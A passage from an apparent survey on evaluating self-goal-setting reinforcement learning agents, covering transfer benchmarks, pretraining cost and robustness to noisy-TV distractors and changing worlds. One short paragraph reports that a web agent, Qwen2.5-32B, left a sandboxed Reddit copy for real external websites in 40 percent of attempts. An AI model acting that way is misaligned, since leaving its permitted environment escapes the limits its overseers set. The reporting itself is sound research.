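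One study compared three sizes of one model on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the airline domain, the larger models had more empowerment and earned more reward. In the retail domain, where the models passed only 3 to 7 percent of tasks, the smaller models had more empowerment. They invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, so their actions affected what they saw next without helping them complete the task. Across both domains, the correlation with reward was 0.71 for empowerment and −0.71 for the entropy of visited states, since better models made fewer distinct calls. But three models in two domains give only six points, and about 7 percent of random orderings would produce a correlation of 0.71 or more.

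One model tested in WebArena, Qwen2.5-32B, had high empowerment but poor results on a copy of the discussion site Reddit. In 40 percent of its attempts, it left the copy for external websites, including the real Reddit, so it was exercising control over things the task did not require.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "competence". In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) distinguish four things psychologists have meant by it: seeing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing well at an intended task, and becoming more capable. They match an empowerment-based method with using a skill, and a method that rewards closeness to a chosen goal with task performance. Qwen's excursions would count as using skills, but task reward measures only performance.

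### A more direct test

An evaluator could test the link by letting many agents practise in the same world, computing their exploration scores, and measuring how often each one reaches a set of held-out goals. The evaluator should leave idle and random agents out of the main correlation, because including them can produce a correlation even if the other agents show none. If the true correlation were 0.5, the evaluator would need about 29 independently trained agents for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Repeating the test on saved copies of each agent from different stages of practice would show whether an agent's competence rises with its own exploration score. If it doesn't, a developer may still be able to use the scores to choose between training methods, but not to judge whether another week of exploration is making an agent better.

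## Does self-directed practice help on later tasks?

An evaluator can also check whether an autotelic agent that has practised learns a later task faster than an agent that never practised. In the first phase, called pretraining, the agent acts without any external reward. In the second, the experimenter sets a downstream task with a reward, and the agent continues to learn. Unlike a test on held-out goals, this test doesn't require an agent that accepts goals, only one that can learn from a reward, so researchers can use it to compare agents that set goals with agents driven only by curiosity.

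### Four results and three controls

The second phase can produce several different results. Suppose a robot arm practises by itself and then has to learn to put a cube in a drawer, while an identical arm learns the same task from scratch. The numbers are invented:

| | After practice | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 10% | 0% |
| Success after 20 attempts | 30% | 0% |
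| Steps needed to reach 80% success | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Success after 10 million steps | 95% | 95% |

The first row is success with no further training (zero-shot performance), and the second is success after a few episodes (few-shot performance). The third is the speed of fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the agent on the task's reward, and the fourth is final performance. A researcher who measured only final performance would conclude that practice was useless, even though it made fine-tuning four times as fast. Final performance can also be lower after practice if the agent acquired habits that are hard to unlearn.

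Each result also needs a control. Training from scratch shows whether the practice helped at all. A random policy shows whether the practised behaviour is better than random actions. A second pretraining method with the same number of steps shows whether the way the agent chose what to practise mattered, since any experience of the world might have helped. For a language-model agent, the control is again an unpractised copy. Cloos and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison in their island experiment.

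Pretrained agents can explore less than agents that move at random. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* compared six pretraining methods in a small U-shaped maze. Random movement covered 76 percent of the maze. When the agents learned from images, five of the six pretrained policies covered less, and only the paper's own method, ROVER, covered more (81 percent). An agent that starts a new task with one of those five policies may be less likely to find the reward by chance than one that moves at random.

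### DIAYN, a common baseline

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a pretraining method that many later studies use for comparison. The method, DIAYN, gives the agent a fixed number of skills, which at first are only labels. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill $z$ at random and follows it to the end. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state $s$ and guesses which skill the agent is using. The agent's reward is

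$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess, and about 2.2 (using natural logarithms) if it is 90 percent sure of the right answer. The agent therefore learns to visit different states under different skills. The method also rewards random variation in its actions, which pushes the skills further apart.

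Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, including a two-legged "half cheetah" that learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. For the second phase, they picked the skill that scored best on the task and fine-tuned it. This was faster than training from scratch on all three robots they tested. However, they left the pretraining steps out of the comparison, assuming that practice without rewards takes negligible resources or that many tasks can share the same practice.

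### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

By 2021 there were many pretraining methods, but researchers had tested them with different learning algorithms on different tasks. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*). It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm called Jaco has to reach four different places. An agent practises for up to 2 million steps without a reward, then gets 100,000 steps to learn each task. Its score is its final performance as a share of what an ordinary agent achieves after training on the task for 2 million steps. The score measures speed of learning, so an agent that learns slowly but ends up better gets no credit for it.

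Laskin and colleagues ran eight methods with the same underlying learning algorithm, so only the internal reward differed. The best methods scored between 40 and 70 percent. Methods that reward prediction errors or uncertainty did about as well as methods that reward varied data, such as APT. The three methods that practise distinct skills, including DIAYN, came last as a group. These three are the closest of the eight to agents that set their own goals, although none of them chooses goals by learning progress. The benchmark leaves out goal-conditioned agents.

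Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill-based methods failed because they had too few skills. DIAYN, for example, had 16. Some older test environments ended an episode when the robot fell over, which indirectly encouraged the agent to stay upright. In the new benchmark, episodes have a fixed length, so the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. If this is right, DIAYN's early success was partly due to an unintended hint about the later tasks.

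Pretraining did not always help. When agents received exact states instead of images, those trained from scratch were competitive with most of the pretrained ones. On the four-legged robot's walking task, an agent without pretraining scored 229 points. Pretraining with the curiosity method RND raised the score to 826, but pretraining with ICM, another curiosity method, lowered it to 143.

More practice often failed to help too. Laskin and colleagues plotted performance against the length of pretraining in 18 comparisons, and in 9 of them performance stayed flat or got worse as pretraining grew longer. For example, APS, a method that combines APT's reward with skills, averaged about 165 points on the four reaching tasks after 100,000 steps of practice, against 100 for an agent trained from scratch. After 2 million steps, it averaged only 84. An evaluator who tested only one of these practice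 lengths could have concluded either that self-directed practice helps a great deal or that it does harm.

### How later work nearly solved the benchmark

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, raised the score on the image version to 93.6 percent. Most of the improvement came from giving the agent a world model, a network that learns to predict what its actions will lead to. Their figures allow a comparison between two agents that both seek out situations where several predictive networks disagree, one without a world model for control and one with it:

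| | No pretraining | Pretraining that rewards disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a world model | 17.7% | 39.0% |
| Agent with a world model | 28.2% | 76.6% |

Pretraining added 21 percentage points to one agent and 48 to the other, although their exploration rewards were nearly the same. A transfer score therefore depends on what the agent can retain from its practice as well as on what it chose to practise. The remaining gains, up to 93.6 percent, came from a different exploration reward, a planning method and a better choice of which networks to keep.

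Rajeswar and colleagues transferred the parts of the agent separately to see which were worth keeping. Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the critic, the network that estimates future reward, consistently made things worse because it had learned to predict the internal reward rather than the task's. Keeping the policy helped the four-legged robot a lot and the walker a little, but hurt the arm. The arm earns a reward only near its target, and a policy trained to explore may keep moving it away.

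Even with a good world model, the agents needed fine-tuning to perform their best. Rajeswar and colleagues let some agents learn the task's reward function in advance, so they could plan for the task without fine-tuning. These agents did better than agents trained from scratch for 100,000 steps, but much worse than the fine-tuned agents.

The benchmark suits world models particularly well because the robot and its surroundings hardly change between the two phases. When Rajeswar and colleagues added delays, noise and changes to the robot's body in the second phase, pretraining still beat 100,000 steps of training from scratch. But its advantage over practice with random actions was clear only when the changes were easy or moderate. They called for new benchmarks in which the world differs between practice and test.

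### Better features or better skills?

An agent that sees only images has to learn to pick out objects before it can learn to move them. Practice can help with this even if the agent acquires no useful skills. Laskin and colleagues therefore tested some agents with images and others with exact states. Agents given exact states have little to gain from better features.

The ROVER paper tested pretraining in a row of five rooms. In one setup, the agent was rewarded for every step towards the goal, so it did not need to explore. Pretraining then gave no significant advantage over starting from scratch when the agent received exact states, but it made learning much faster when the agent received images. The paper attributes this to the network that processes the images. Pretraining did help with exact states when the agent had no guidance towards the goal. That gain had to come from the behaviour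 learned in pretraining, because there were no features to transfer.

Another agent can also learn from the record of everything an agent did during practice. In the same paper, two algorithms learned from records produced by several methods, without collecting any new experience. With ROVER's data, one algorithm learned to reach a goal in the farthest room in 26 steps, but it never reached that goal with data from CIC, a skill-based method. With the other algorithm, CIC's data gave the better average, though results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. A method's ranking can therefore depend on whether researchers transfer its data or its policy.

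Skills can also fail to transfer because they are tied to the situation where the agent learned them. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) traces some failures on later tasks to skill policies that depend on global context. For instance, a robot's way of walking might work only in the part of the arena where it practised. Removing this dependence improved transfer, but the method's training objective still makes it hard to learn the small, precise movements needed for handling objects.

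### ULEE and a hundred thousand unfamiliar tasks

In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) tested an agent that sets its own goals in worlds that change between practice and test. The method, ULEE, trains a policy that is not told its goal, which prepares it for a test where the task is not explained. During practice, the agent spends a series of episodes in one world with one goal, and the policy receives a reward when it reaches that goal. The policy's input includes its recent observations, actions and rewards, so it can learn to search and then repeat what worked, without any change to its weights.

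ULEE uses two networks besides its main policy to choose goals. One is a policy that searches each world for states that would make difficult goals. The other predicts how often the main policy would still fail at each candidate after several episodes of trying. ULEE then picks at random among goals with a predicted failure rate between 10 and 90 percent. Florensa and colleagues used the same range for their maze robot, but they measured success without an adaptation period.

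The tasks come from *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), a collection of grid worlds released with millions of ready-made tasks. Pappalardo used 13-by-13 grids with four or six rooms, and the agent sees only a 5-by-5 area at a time. A task might be to hold a certain object or to place it next to another. Each world also has rules, such as one that turns two adjacent objects into a third. In the easiest of the three benchmarks, the agent can reach the goal directly. In the other two, it may first have to trigger up to two rules, and some rules lead to dead ends.

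Each level of difficulty had a million combinations of goal, rules and objects. The agent practised in 900,000 of them with the goals removed, and Pappalardo reserved the other 100,000 for evaluation. The evaluation worlds combined familiar kinds of objects and rules in unfamiliar ways. Pappalardo trained each method four times and tested each resulting agent on 16,384 of the reserved tasks.

Within 20 episodes, ULEE reached more than twice as many goals as either DIAYN or random behaviour on all three benchmarks. A goal counts if the agent reached it at least once, so this measures how well the agent searches, not whether it can repeat a success.

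Repeated success shows up in the return, the total reward per episode. An agent that reaches the goal at step $t$ of 256 earns

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{256}$$

and earns nothing if it fails. ULEE's average return rose by up to a factor of three between its first and thirtieth episodes. The comparison is with its own early attempts and not with another method. It also does not mean that the agent solved three times as many tasks, because reaching the same goal sooner also raises the return. An agent that cuts its time from 200 steps to 50 raises its return from 0.30 to 0.82.

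The average also hides how unevenly the agent performed across tasks. Pappalardo reports returns by percentile, and in two of the three benchmarks ULEE earned nothing on 60 percent of the tasks, even in the last 10 of 30 episodes, so the average return there comes entirely from the other 40 percent.

Pappalardo then fine-tuned the agents on a fixed set of 2,048 tasks for up to a billion steps. ULEE stayed ahead of DIAYN and of two agents trained from scratch, one of which had a curiosity bonus. DIAYN gave at most a slight head start, which soon disappeared. On the two harder benchmarks, the methods without ULEE's pretraining solved at most 60 percent of the tasks, and no method reached 80 percent. ULEE also gave agents a better start when they went on to train on the 900,000 practice worlds with their original goals restored.

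DIAYN is an imperfect control for the value of self-set goals. Both methods practised for 5 billion steps, but ULEE used another 25 percent for its goal search. The extra steps probably matter little, since DIAYN's results levelled off or declined with longer practice. A larger difference is that ULEE learns to adapt from one episode to the next, while DIAYN can only try its ten skills and keep the best one. Pappalardo's comparison with a simpler version of ULEE is more informative. When a random policy proposed the goals, the agent improved over the first few episodes and then stopped, so the way ULEE finds its goals seems to matter.

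The practice was also subject to some outside influence, because Pappalardo chose the settings of both methods partly based on how well they did on tasks from the practice worlds. The agents never received the rewards from those tasks, but the rewards influenced which version of each agent took the final test.

### How the goal space decides the result

ULEE's designer still has to decide what counts as a goal. Pappalardo tried two definitions. In the first, a goal is the number of objects of each kind on the grid, such as one red ball and no yellow keys. In the second, it is the exact arrangement of the grid and the agent's position. DIAYN's discriminator used the same two descriptions, so each method has two versions.

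After practice in the four-room worlds, the agents faced a set of older grid tasks with different layouts. In the task called Unlock, which requires opening a locked door, ULEE earned an average return of 0.75 with object counts and 0.02 with exact arrangements. The learning method was the same, and random behaviour earned 0.03. Averages over two groups of these tasks show that the advantage can also go the other way:

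| | Three unlocking tasks | Four empty-room tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| DIAYN, object counts | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| DIAYN, exact arrangement | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| ULEE, object counts | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| ULEE, exact arrangement | 0.02 | 0.58 |

A likely explanation is that walking across a room changes no object counts, so an agent with count goals has to pick things up, open doors or trigger rules to achieve anything. When goals are exact arrangements, standing somewhere else is a new goal, so the agent can spend its practice walking. That prepares it well for an empty room, where it only has to walk to a target. Results for the empty rooms varied a lot between the four training runs, so the order in that column is uncertain, but the difference on the unlocking tasks is far too large to be noise.

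An evaluator who used only the unlocking tasks would conclude that ULEE is far better than DIAYN, while one who used only the empty rooms might prefer DIAYN. Object counts did not help DIAYN open doors either, so a suitable goal space was necessary here but not sufficient. A fair comparison between two ways of choosing goals should therefore use the same goal space for both, and preferably be repeated with other goal spaces.

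### When does practice pay for itself?

Practice costs time and computing power, which a graph of fine-tuning speed usually leaves out. Let $P$ be the number of pretraining steps, $S$ the number of steps needed to learn a task from scratch, and $F$ the number needed after pretraining. Pretraining pays for itself once the number of tasks exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{P}{S - F}$$

The arm in the first example needed 2 million steps from scratch and 0.5 million after practice, so practice saved 1.5 million steps per task. If it practised for 100 million steps, $N^*$ is 66.7, and the practice pays off from the 67th task:

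| Tasks | Total steps from scratch | Total steps with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 100.5 million |
| 66 | 132 million | 133 million |
| 67 | 134 million | 133.5 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 million | 600 million |

Someone with a single task would be much better off training for it directly. *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training* (2026) applies the same calculation outside reinforcement learning, to models that simulate particle detectors. Pretraining took 852 hours of computing and saved about 179 hours per detector, so it saved time overall after about five detectors. A reduced version that took 45 hours saved time overall with the first detector.

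The formula counts all steps equally. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a reward may require human feedback, while acting in the world takes almost no resources. If a step of practice counts as a tenth of a step with a reward, the arm's practice is worthwhile from the 7th task onward. Practice is much slower on a physical robot. ULEE's 6.25 billion steps ran on a single graphics card, but a robot that acts ten times per second would need about 20 years for them.

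The 6.25 billion pretraining steps come to about 3 million for each of the 2,048 tasks used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning took at most half a million steps per task. Counting only steps, pretraining for these tasks would be worthwhile only if learning each one equally well from scratch took over 3 million more steps than fine-tuning did. The experiment was too short to show whether it would. Pretraining comes to only 62,500 steps per task when divided among all 100,000 evaluation tasks.

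How efficient pretraining looks therefore depends heavily on which tasks one counts. The paper on ROVER divides the number of pretraining steps by the number of places that could serve as a goal. In a seven-room world with 153 such places, pretraining took 10,800 steps, or about 70 per possible task. For someone who only ever wants the agent to go to five of those places, the figure is 2,160 steps per task.

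*CODE-SHARP* (2026) includes practice steps in its training total. Its agents explored the survival game Craftax-Classic for 100 million steps, then trained for another 200 million on the discovered skills that lead to mining diamonds. The paper compares this total of 300 million steps with a billion for a method trained specifically to mine diamonds. That method's figures come from its own publication and the conditions were not identical, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many fewer steps were needed.

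### Transfer is not the purpose of the practice

In their survey, Colas and colleagues hope that autotelic agents will eventually outperform specialized agents on the specialists' own tasks. But they warn against treating performance on downstream tasks as the objective of the learning phase. They argue that human skill discovery does not aim at any particular future task, but emerged from evolution, which favoured reproductive success.

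A developer who keeps adjusting an agent to raise its transfer score will tend to choose a goal space that suits the test. For example, goals based on object counts suit tasks with locked doors, and a developer who chose them for that reason would have partly told the agent what to learn. The agent would still choose its own goals, but from a space shaped around the test tasks.

A low transfer score is also weak evidence that an agent learned nothing. For example, the walker in Laskin and colleagues' benchmark could learn to crawl, balance on one leg and roll during practice, but gain little on the tested tasks of standing, walking, running and flipping.

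## Do the skills survive distractors and a changing world?

An autotelic agent has to find out which goals are impossible by trying them, whereas an engineer who writes a list of tasks can leave those out. The agent can spend all its practice on goals that it can't reach, that succeed only by luck, or that it mastered long ago. If it picks at random among 11 families of goals, of which 4 are learnable, it spends about 64 percent of its practice on goals that teach it nothing. A test world that contains only learnable things can't reveal this weakness.

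Robustness tests add unlearnable things to the world on purpose, or change the world while the agent is learning. An evaluator can vary at least five conditions:

| Condition | Example | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable objects | Cubes that drift around beyond the arm's reach | The agent keeps trying to push them |
| Random outcomes | A TV that shows a random picture when the agent presses a button | The agent keeps pressing |
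| Impossible goals | One particular picture on that TV | The agent practises without progress |
| A change in the body | A sensor that misreports a cube's position | A mastered skill stops working |
| A change in the world | Mushrooms that turn from food into poison | The agent keeps collecting them |

The drifting cubes and the TV are distractors, parts of the environment that draw the agent's attention but can't be controlled, even with learning. The faulty sensor and the poisonous mushrooms are examples of non-stationarity, or change during learning. The set of goals can also grow during training, as it did in one of Gaven and colleagues' tests of MAGELLAN.

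### The noisy TV

The best-known distractor is a television showing random pictures. It causes trouble for agents whose reward is the error in their own predictions. Such an agent has a learned model $f$ that predicts what it will see next from its current observation $x_t$ and its action $a_t$. Its reward is

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ turns an image into features.

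In an unfamiliar room the model predicts badly, so the agent gets a high reward for looking around. As the model improves, the reward shrinks, and the agent gets more by moving to the next room. A TV that shows a random picture at every press of a button breaks this cycle. The model can't learn to predict the next picture, so the reward for pressing stays high while the reward everywhere else fades. Training favours the actions that bring the most reward, so the agent ends up staying at the TV and pressing the button.

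Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built this thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from a goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. An agent driven only by curiosity would not have the goal's reward to draw it away from the TV.

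One of the two versions in this experiment used features designed to resist distraction. A network learned them by using the images before and after each action to predict which action the agent had taken. These features should leave out anything the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. But the agent's action changed the TV channel, so the picture on the screen helped identify the action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as a vulnerability to TVs with a remote control. An agent that ignores a TV flickering by itself may still be distracted by one it can control.

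Burda and colleagues also point out that an agent will keep making errors even in a perfectly regular world if its model is too simple or it sees too little of its surroundings. The same object can therefore distract one agent and give another useful practice.

### Why learning progress should ignore noise

Let $b$ be the average error that even the best possible model makes on a random picture. An agent rewarded for its errors keeps earning about $b$ each time it looks at the TV. An agent rewarded for learning progress, here the decrease in its errors, eventually earns $b - b = 0$ on average.

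Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid every cell had a fixed pattern, and in the other half the pattern was random at each visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error over the whole pattern is $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half:

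| What the agent's reward was based on | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Decrease in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above a learned estimate of $b$ | 1.86 |
| Error above the true $b$ | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half, since a model that answered 0.5 for every pixel would have done just as well. The agent rewarded for learning progress did much better, but still worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the progress estimate, which varies a lot between visits because it rests on a single picture. The estimate is probably also slightly biased, because training on a random picture makes that picture a little easier to predict, which looks like progress. Their method trains a second network to estimate how much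 error will remain in each cell, and rewards only the error above that estimate. Random movement did unusually well here because the grid had no walls.

A smoother estimate of progress can work better. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trained a network to predict how large the previous model's error would have been, and rewarded the agent when the current model did better than that. They compared seven methods in a simulation of a car in a valley, and measured coverage over 100 combinations of position and speed. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. Three of the methods show how much the ranking changed:

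| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Learning progress ranked fifth of the seven methods when there was no noise and first when there was. Its lead over disagreement is uncertain because there were only five runs and their results varied widely, but the drop in the prediction-error method's performance is far too large to be chance. In the game Space Invaders, the method that scored highest without noise lost its entire score with noise. An evaluator who tested only without noise would have recommended some of the most fragile methods.

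### GRIMGEP and goals made of images

The same TV can distract agents that choose their own goals, even if they don't predict anything. Many of them pick goals from the images they have seen and favour the rarest ones, so that they practise a wide range of skills. Every random picture on a TV is rare, so these agents keep choosing these pictures as goals.

*GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) tested two such agents, CountBased and Skewfit, in a simulated flat with three rooms and 14 objects. One of the agent's actions turned a TV on or off. When on, the TV showed one of 50,000 photographs at random, with a 10 percent chance of changing the picture at each step. The agent could not choose the picture, so a goal that showed a particular one was almost impossible to reach.

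GRIMGEP is an addition to agents of this kind. It sorts the images an agent has seen into clusters, using a network that had already learned to recognize objects. The agent picks a cluster based on its absolute learning progress there, and only then picks a rare image within the cluster. The researchers tested the agents on 20 goal images of objects other than the TV. The score, an F1 score, is 1 if the agent ends up seeing exactly the objects in the goal image. Averages over 15 runs were:

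| Agent | Score alone | Score with GRIMGEP | TV goals alone | TV goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBased | 0.15 | 0.48 | 80% | 10% |
| Skewfit, mild preference for rare images | 0.33 | 0.52 | 45% | 10% |
| Skewfit, strong preference for rare images | 0.37 | 0.54 | 23% | 15% |

Without GRIMGEP, CountBased chose goals involving the TV four-fifths of the time. The agents without GRIMGEP also got worse at the test goals as training went on, because they kept practising impossible goals while their other skills decayed.

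Learning progress explains only part of this improvement. Kovač and colleagues also ran a version of CountBased that picked clusters at random, and it did not choose the TV too often either. Clustering the images was enough to prevent that, because the TV pictures no longer counted as thousands of separate rare images. But this version mostly set goals near the clock it faced at the start, while the version with learning progress went on to the other rooms. The clusters also depended on a network already trained to recognize everyday objects, and such a network would be less useful in a world of unfamiliar shapes.

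### CURIOUS and its faulty sensor

An earlier agent, the robot arm CURIOUS, received object positions directly, so it had no images to sort. In 2019 Colas and colleagues tested how it coped with distractors, forgetting and a faulty sensor. They compared it with an arm that had the same network but chose its modules, or families of goals, at random instead of by learning progress. They scored both arms on achievable goals in separate test episodes, so CURIOUS's self-tests influenced what it practised but did not count towards its score.

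The distractor test added zero, four or seven impossible modules, in which the arm had to push a randomly moving cube that was out of reach. The cubes' positions also added useless numbers to the arm's input. The advantage of CURIOUS over random choice grew with the number of impossible modules. With seven of them, an arm that chose modules at random wasted 64 percent of its practice. CURIOUS would waste only about 13 percent if it measured no progress on those seven and made 20 percent of its choices at random, as in the earlier example.

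In one run, forgetting occurred without any intervention: success at picking up and placing fell after about 80,000 episodes, while the arm was training on other modules. Because CURIOUS responds to losses as well as gains, the arm then practised this module more. A single run can't show how much this helped compared with choosing modules at random, and the researchers couldn't cause forgetting on demand, so they created a disturbance that they could time exactly.

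In this experiment the modules were reaching, pushing cube 1, picking up and placing cube 1, and pushing cube 2. After 237,500 episodes, and for the rest of the run, the sensor reported cube 2 at a small, constant distance from its true position. Average success over the four modules fell by about a quarter, as expected if the arm could no longer push cube 2 at all. CURIOUS took 43,000 episodes to return to 95 percent of its earlier performance, 45 percent fewer than the 78,000 needed by the arm with random goal choice. The difference was highly significant over ten runs of each version.

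The 95 percent threshold is less demanding than it sounds because it applies to the average across all four modules. An arm that had mastered all four before the fault would pass after relearning to push cube 2 in only 80 percent of attempts. The random arm also recovered, so choosing goals by learning progress sped up recovery but was not necessary for it. Random choice gives the broken skill a quarter of the practice when there are four modules, but would give it only a twentieth if there were 20, so the advantage of CURIOUS would probably be larger with more modules.

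Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of progress reacts slowly because it averages over past tests. The arm keeps practising some modules after mastering them and detects late that a difficult one has become learnable. They also expect forgetting to become a bigger problem as more modules share one network.

### Four measures of change

Recovery time is one of four useful measures when something changes during learning. The others are the size of the initial drop, the forgetting of old goals, and the loss of the ability to learn new ones. If $C_0$ is the agent's competence just before a change at time $t_0$, and $C(t)$ its competence at time $t$, the drop is $C_0 - C(t_0)$ and the recovery time is

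$$T = \min\{\, t : C(t_0 + t) \ge 0.95\, C_0 \,\}$$

Agents can recover at very different speeds from two changes that cause about the same drop. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measured how much agents gained from stored experience of earlier tasks, before and after their environment changed. This advantage fell by 36.0 points when the environment's structure changed and by 36.6 when the agents' tools changed. By the fourth task after the change, it was only 0.2 points below its earlier level in the first case but still 8.7 points below in the second.

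Measures of forgetting come from continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that have to keep learning as their tasks or their world change. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists average performance, forgetting and transfer among the standard measures. Suppose an agent learns $K$ tasks one after another, and let $R_{i,j}$ be its success on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Its forgetting of task $j$ is

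$$F_j = R_{j,j} - R_{K,j}$$

An agent may also remember everything and become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures plasticity by averaging $R_{j,j}$, the success on each task immediately after learning it. A low average may only mean that the tasks were hard, so an evaluator should also train a new agent on each task for the same length of time. An invented example shows the difference:

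| | Success at pushing | Success at stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent after learning to push | 90% | 0% |
| Same agent after learning to stack | 60% | 50% |
| New agent trained only to stack | Not tested | 80% |

Forgetting has lowered the agent's success at pushing by 30 percentage points. Its success at stacking is also 30 points below the new agent's, so its earlier practice has made it worse at learning.

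An agent that never learned to push has nothing to forget, so it gets a perfect forgetting score of zero. The score also compares only two moments, so it misses a skill that the agent lost and regained in between. Autotelic agents move back and forth between goals, so there is no single moment when a task ends. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) notes that forgetting is not well defined when the boundaries between tasks are blurred. An evaluator can instead test the agent on the same goals at regular intervals and compare its final success rate with its best earlier one. Each test should include many attempts, because the best of several noisy results is usually too high and makes forgetting look worse than it is.

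### What recent work on continual learning found

How well an agent currently performs an old task is a poor guide to how quickly it could relearn the task after losing the skill. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, trained agents on a cycle of grid-world tasks, returning to each task after the agent had learned others. Their method stored around 256 varied policies for each task. When a task began, the agent briefly tried some of the stored policies and continued training from a promising one. It relearned returning tasks faster than agents that kept a single policy. The policy that had performed best on an old task was often not the best starting point for a new one.

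*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied loss of plasticity in a grid world where an agent collects mushrooms and sees only the area around it. Some mushrooms earned a reward in one region and a penalty in the other, and the two regions swapped every 250,000 steps. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, did worse and worse as the switches accumulated. DQN, another standard algorithm, declined only slightly.

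The researchers also stopped some agents from learning halfway through. These frozen agents performed worse afterwards because they could collect mushrooms effectively only in the region that had been good when they stopped learning. Freezing a copy of the agent is a useful control for any test with a changing world. If the frozen copy does as well as the agent that keeps learning, the change was too mild to require adaptation.

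Pulling the network's weights back towards their starting values prevented PPO's decline, but giving the agent a memory helped more. A version of PPO with memory performed nearly as well as a search program that was given the position and value of every mushroom. It still did worse when its weights were frozen, so it had not found one policy that worked in both regions. An agent's apparent failure to keep learning can therefore be partly due to a lack of memory.

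None of the agents coped well with endless novelty. In the hardest version, a species of mushroom died out after the agent had eaten 10,000 of them, and one with a new colour and value replaced it. All the learning agents stopped improving early in the 10 million steps and still did worse than the search programs. Tang and colleagues gave their agents an external reward, so these results concern learning under change, not the choice of goals. An autotelic agent would face the same difficulties and would also have to notice which of its goals had become worth practising again.

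### Disturbances nobody thought of

The tests described so far include only disturbances that an experimenter thought of, but an automated search can widen the range. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used one to look for weaknesses in trained agents that play a football video game. The search repeatedly altered the starting situation and kept the cases where the agent did much worse than a reference player. It divided the pitch into 160 areas and looked for failures with the ball in each, which kept it from finding the same weakness repeatedly. Such a search finds failures that nobody predicted, but only among the things the experimenter allowed it to alter, so a search over ball positions can't reveal what happens when a camera gets dirty.

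Success against one disturbance is also weak evidence about others. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) evaluated five systems that had to keep learning, from simulated drones to players of a strategy game. They concluded that no single measure was enough, because a system can meet one condition of lifelong learning and fail another. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between old and new tasks. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) notes that researchers have tried few of the proposed methods on physical machines, where several things may go wrong at once.

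An agent that ignores everything new will also look robust, because it won't watch the TV or forget what it knew. The version of GRIMGEP that picked clusters at random came close to this, since it avoided the TV but rarely set itself goals far from the clock. Distractor tests should therefore include something new that the agent can learn. For example, an evaluator could install two TVs, one that shows random pictures and one on which each button always brings up its own picture. A good agent would learn to operate the second and lose interest in the first.

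Impossible goals can also become possible. An evaluator could move one of the out-of-reach cubes within the arm's reach halfway through training and count the episodes until the arm learns to push it. With 11 modules and 20 percent random choice, CURIOUS would choose to practise a given module with no measured progress only about once in 55 episodes. With less random choice, it would waste less time on cubes that stay out of reach but take longer to discover that one of them had moved.

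## What do the agent's own estimates and notes reveal?

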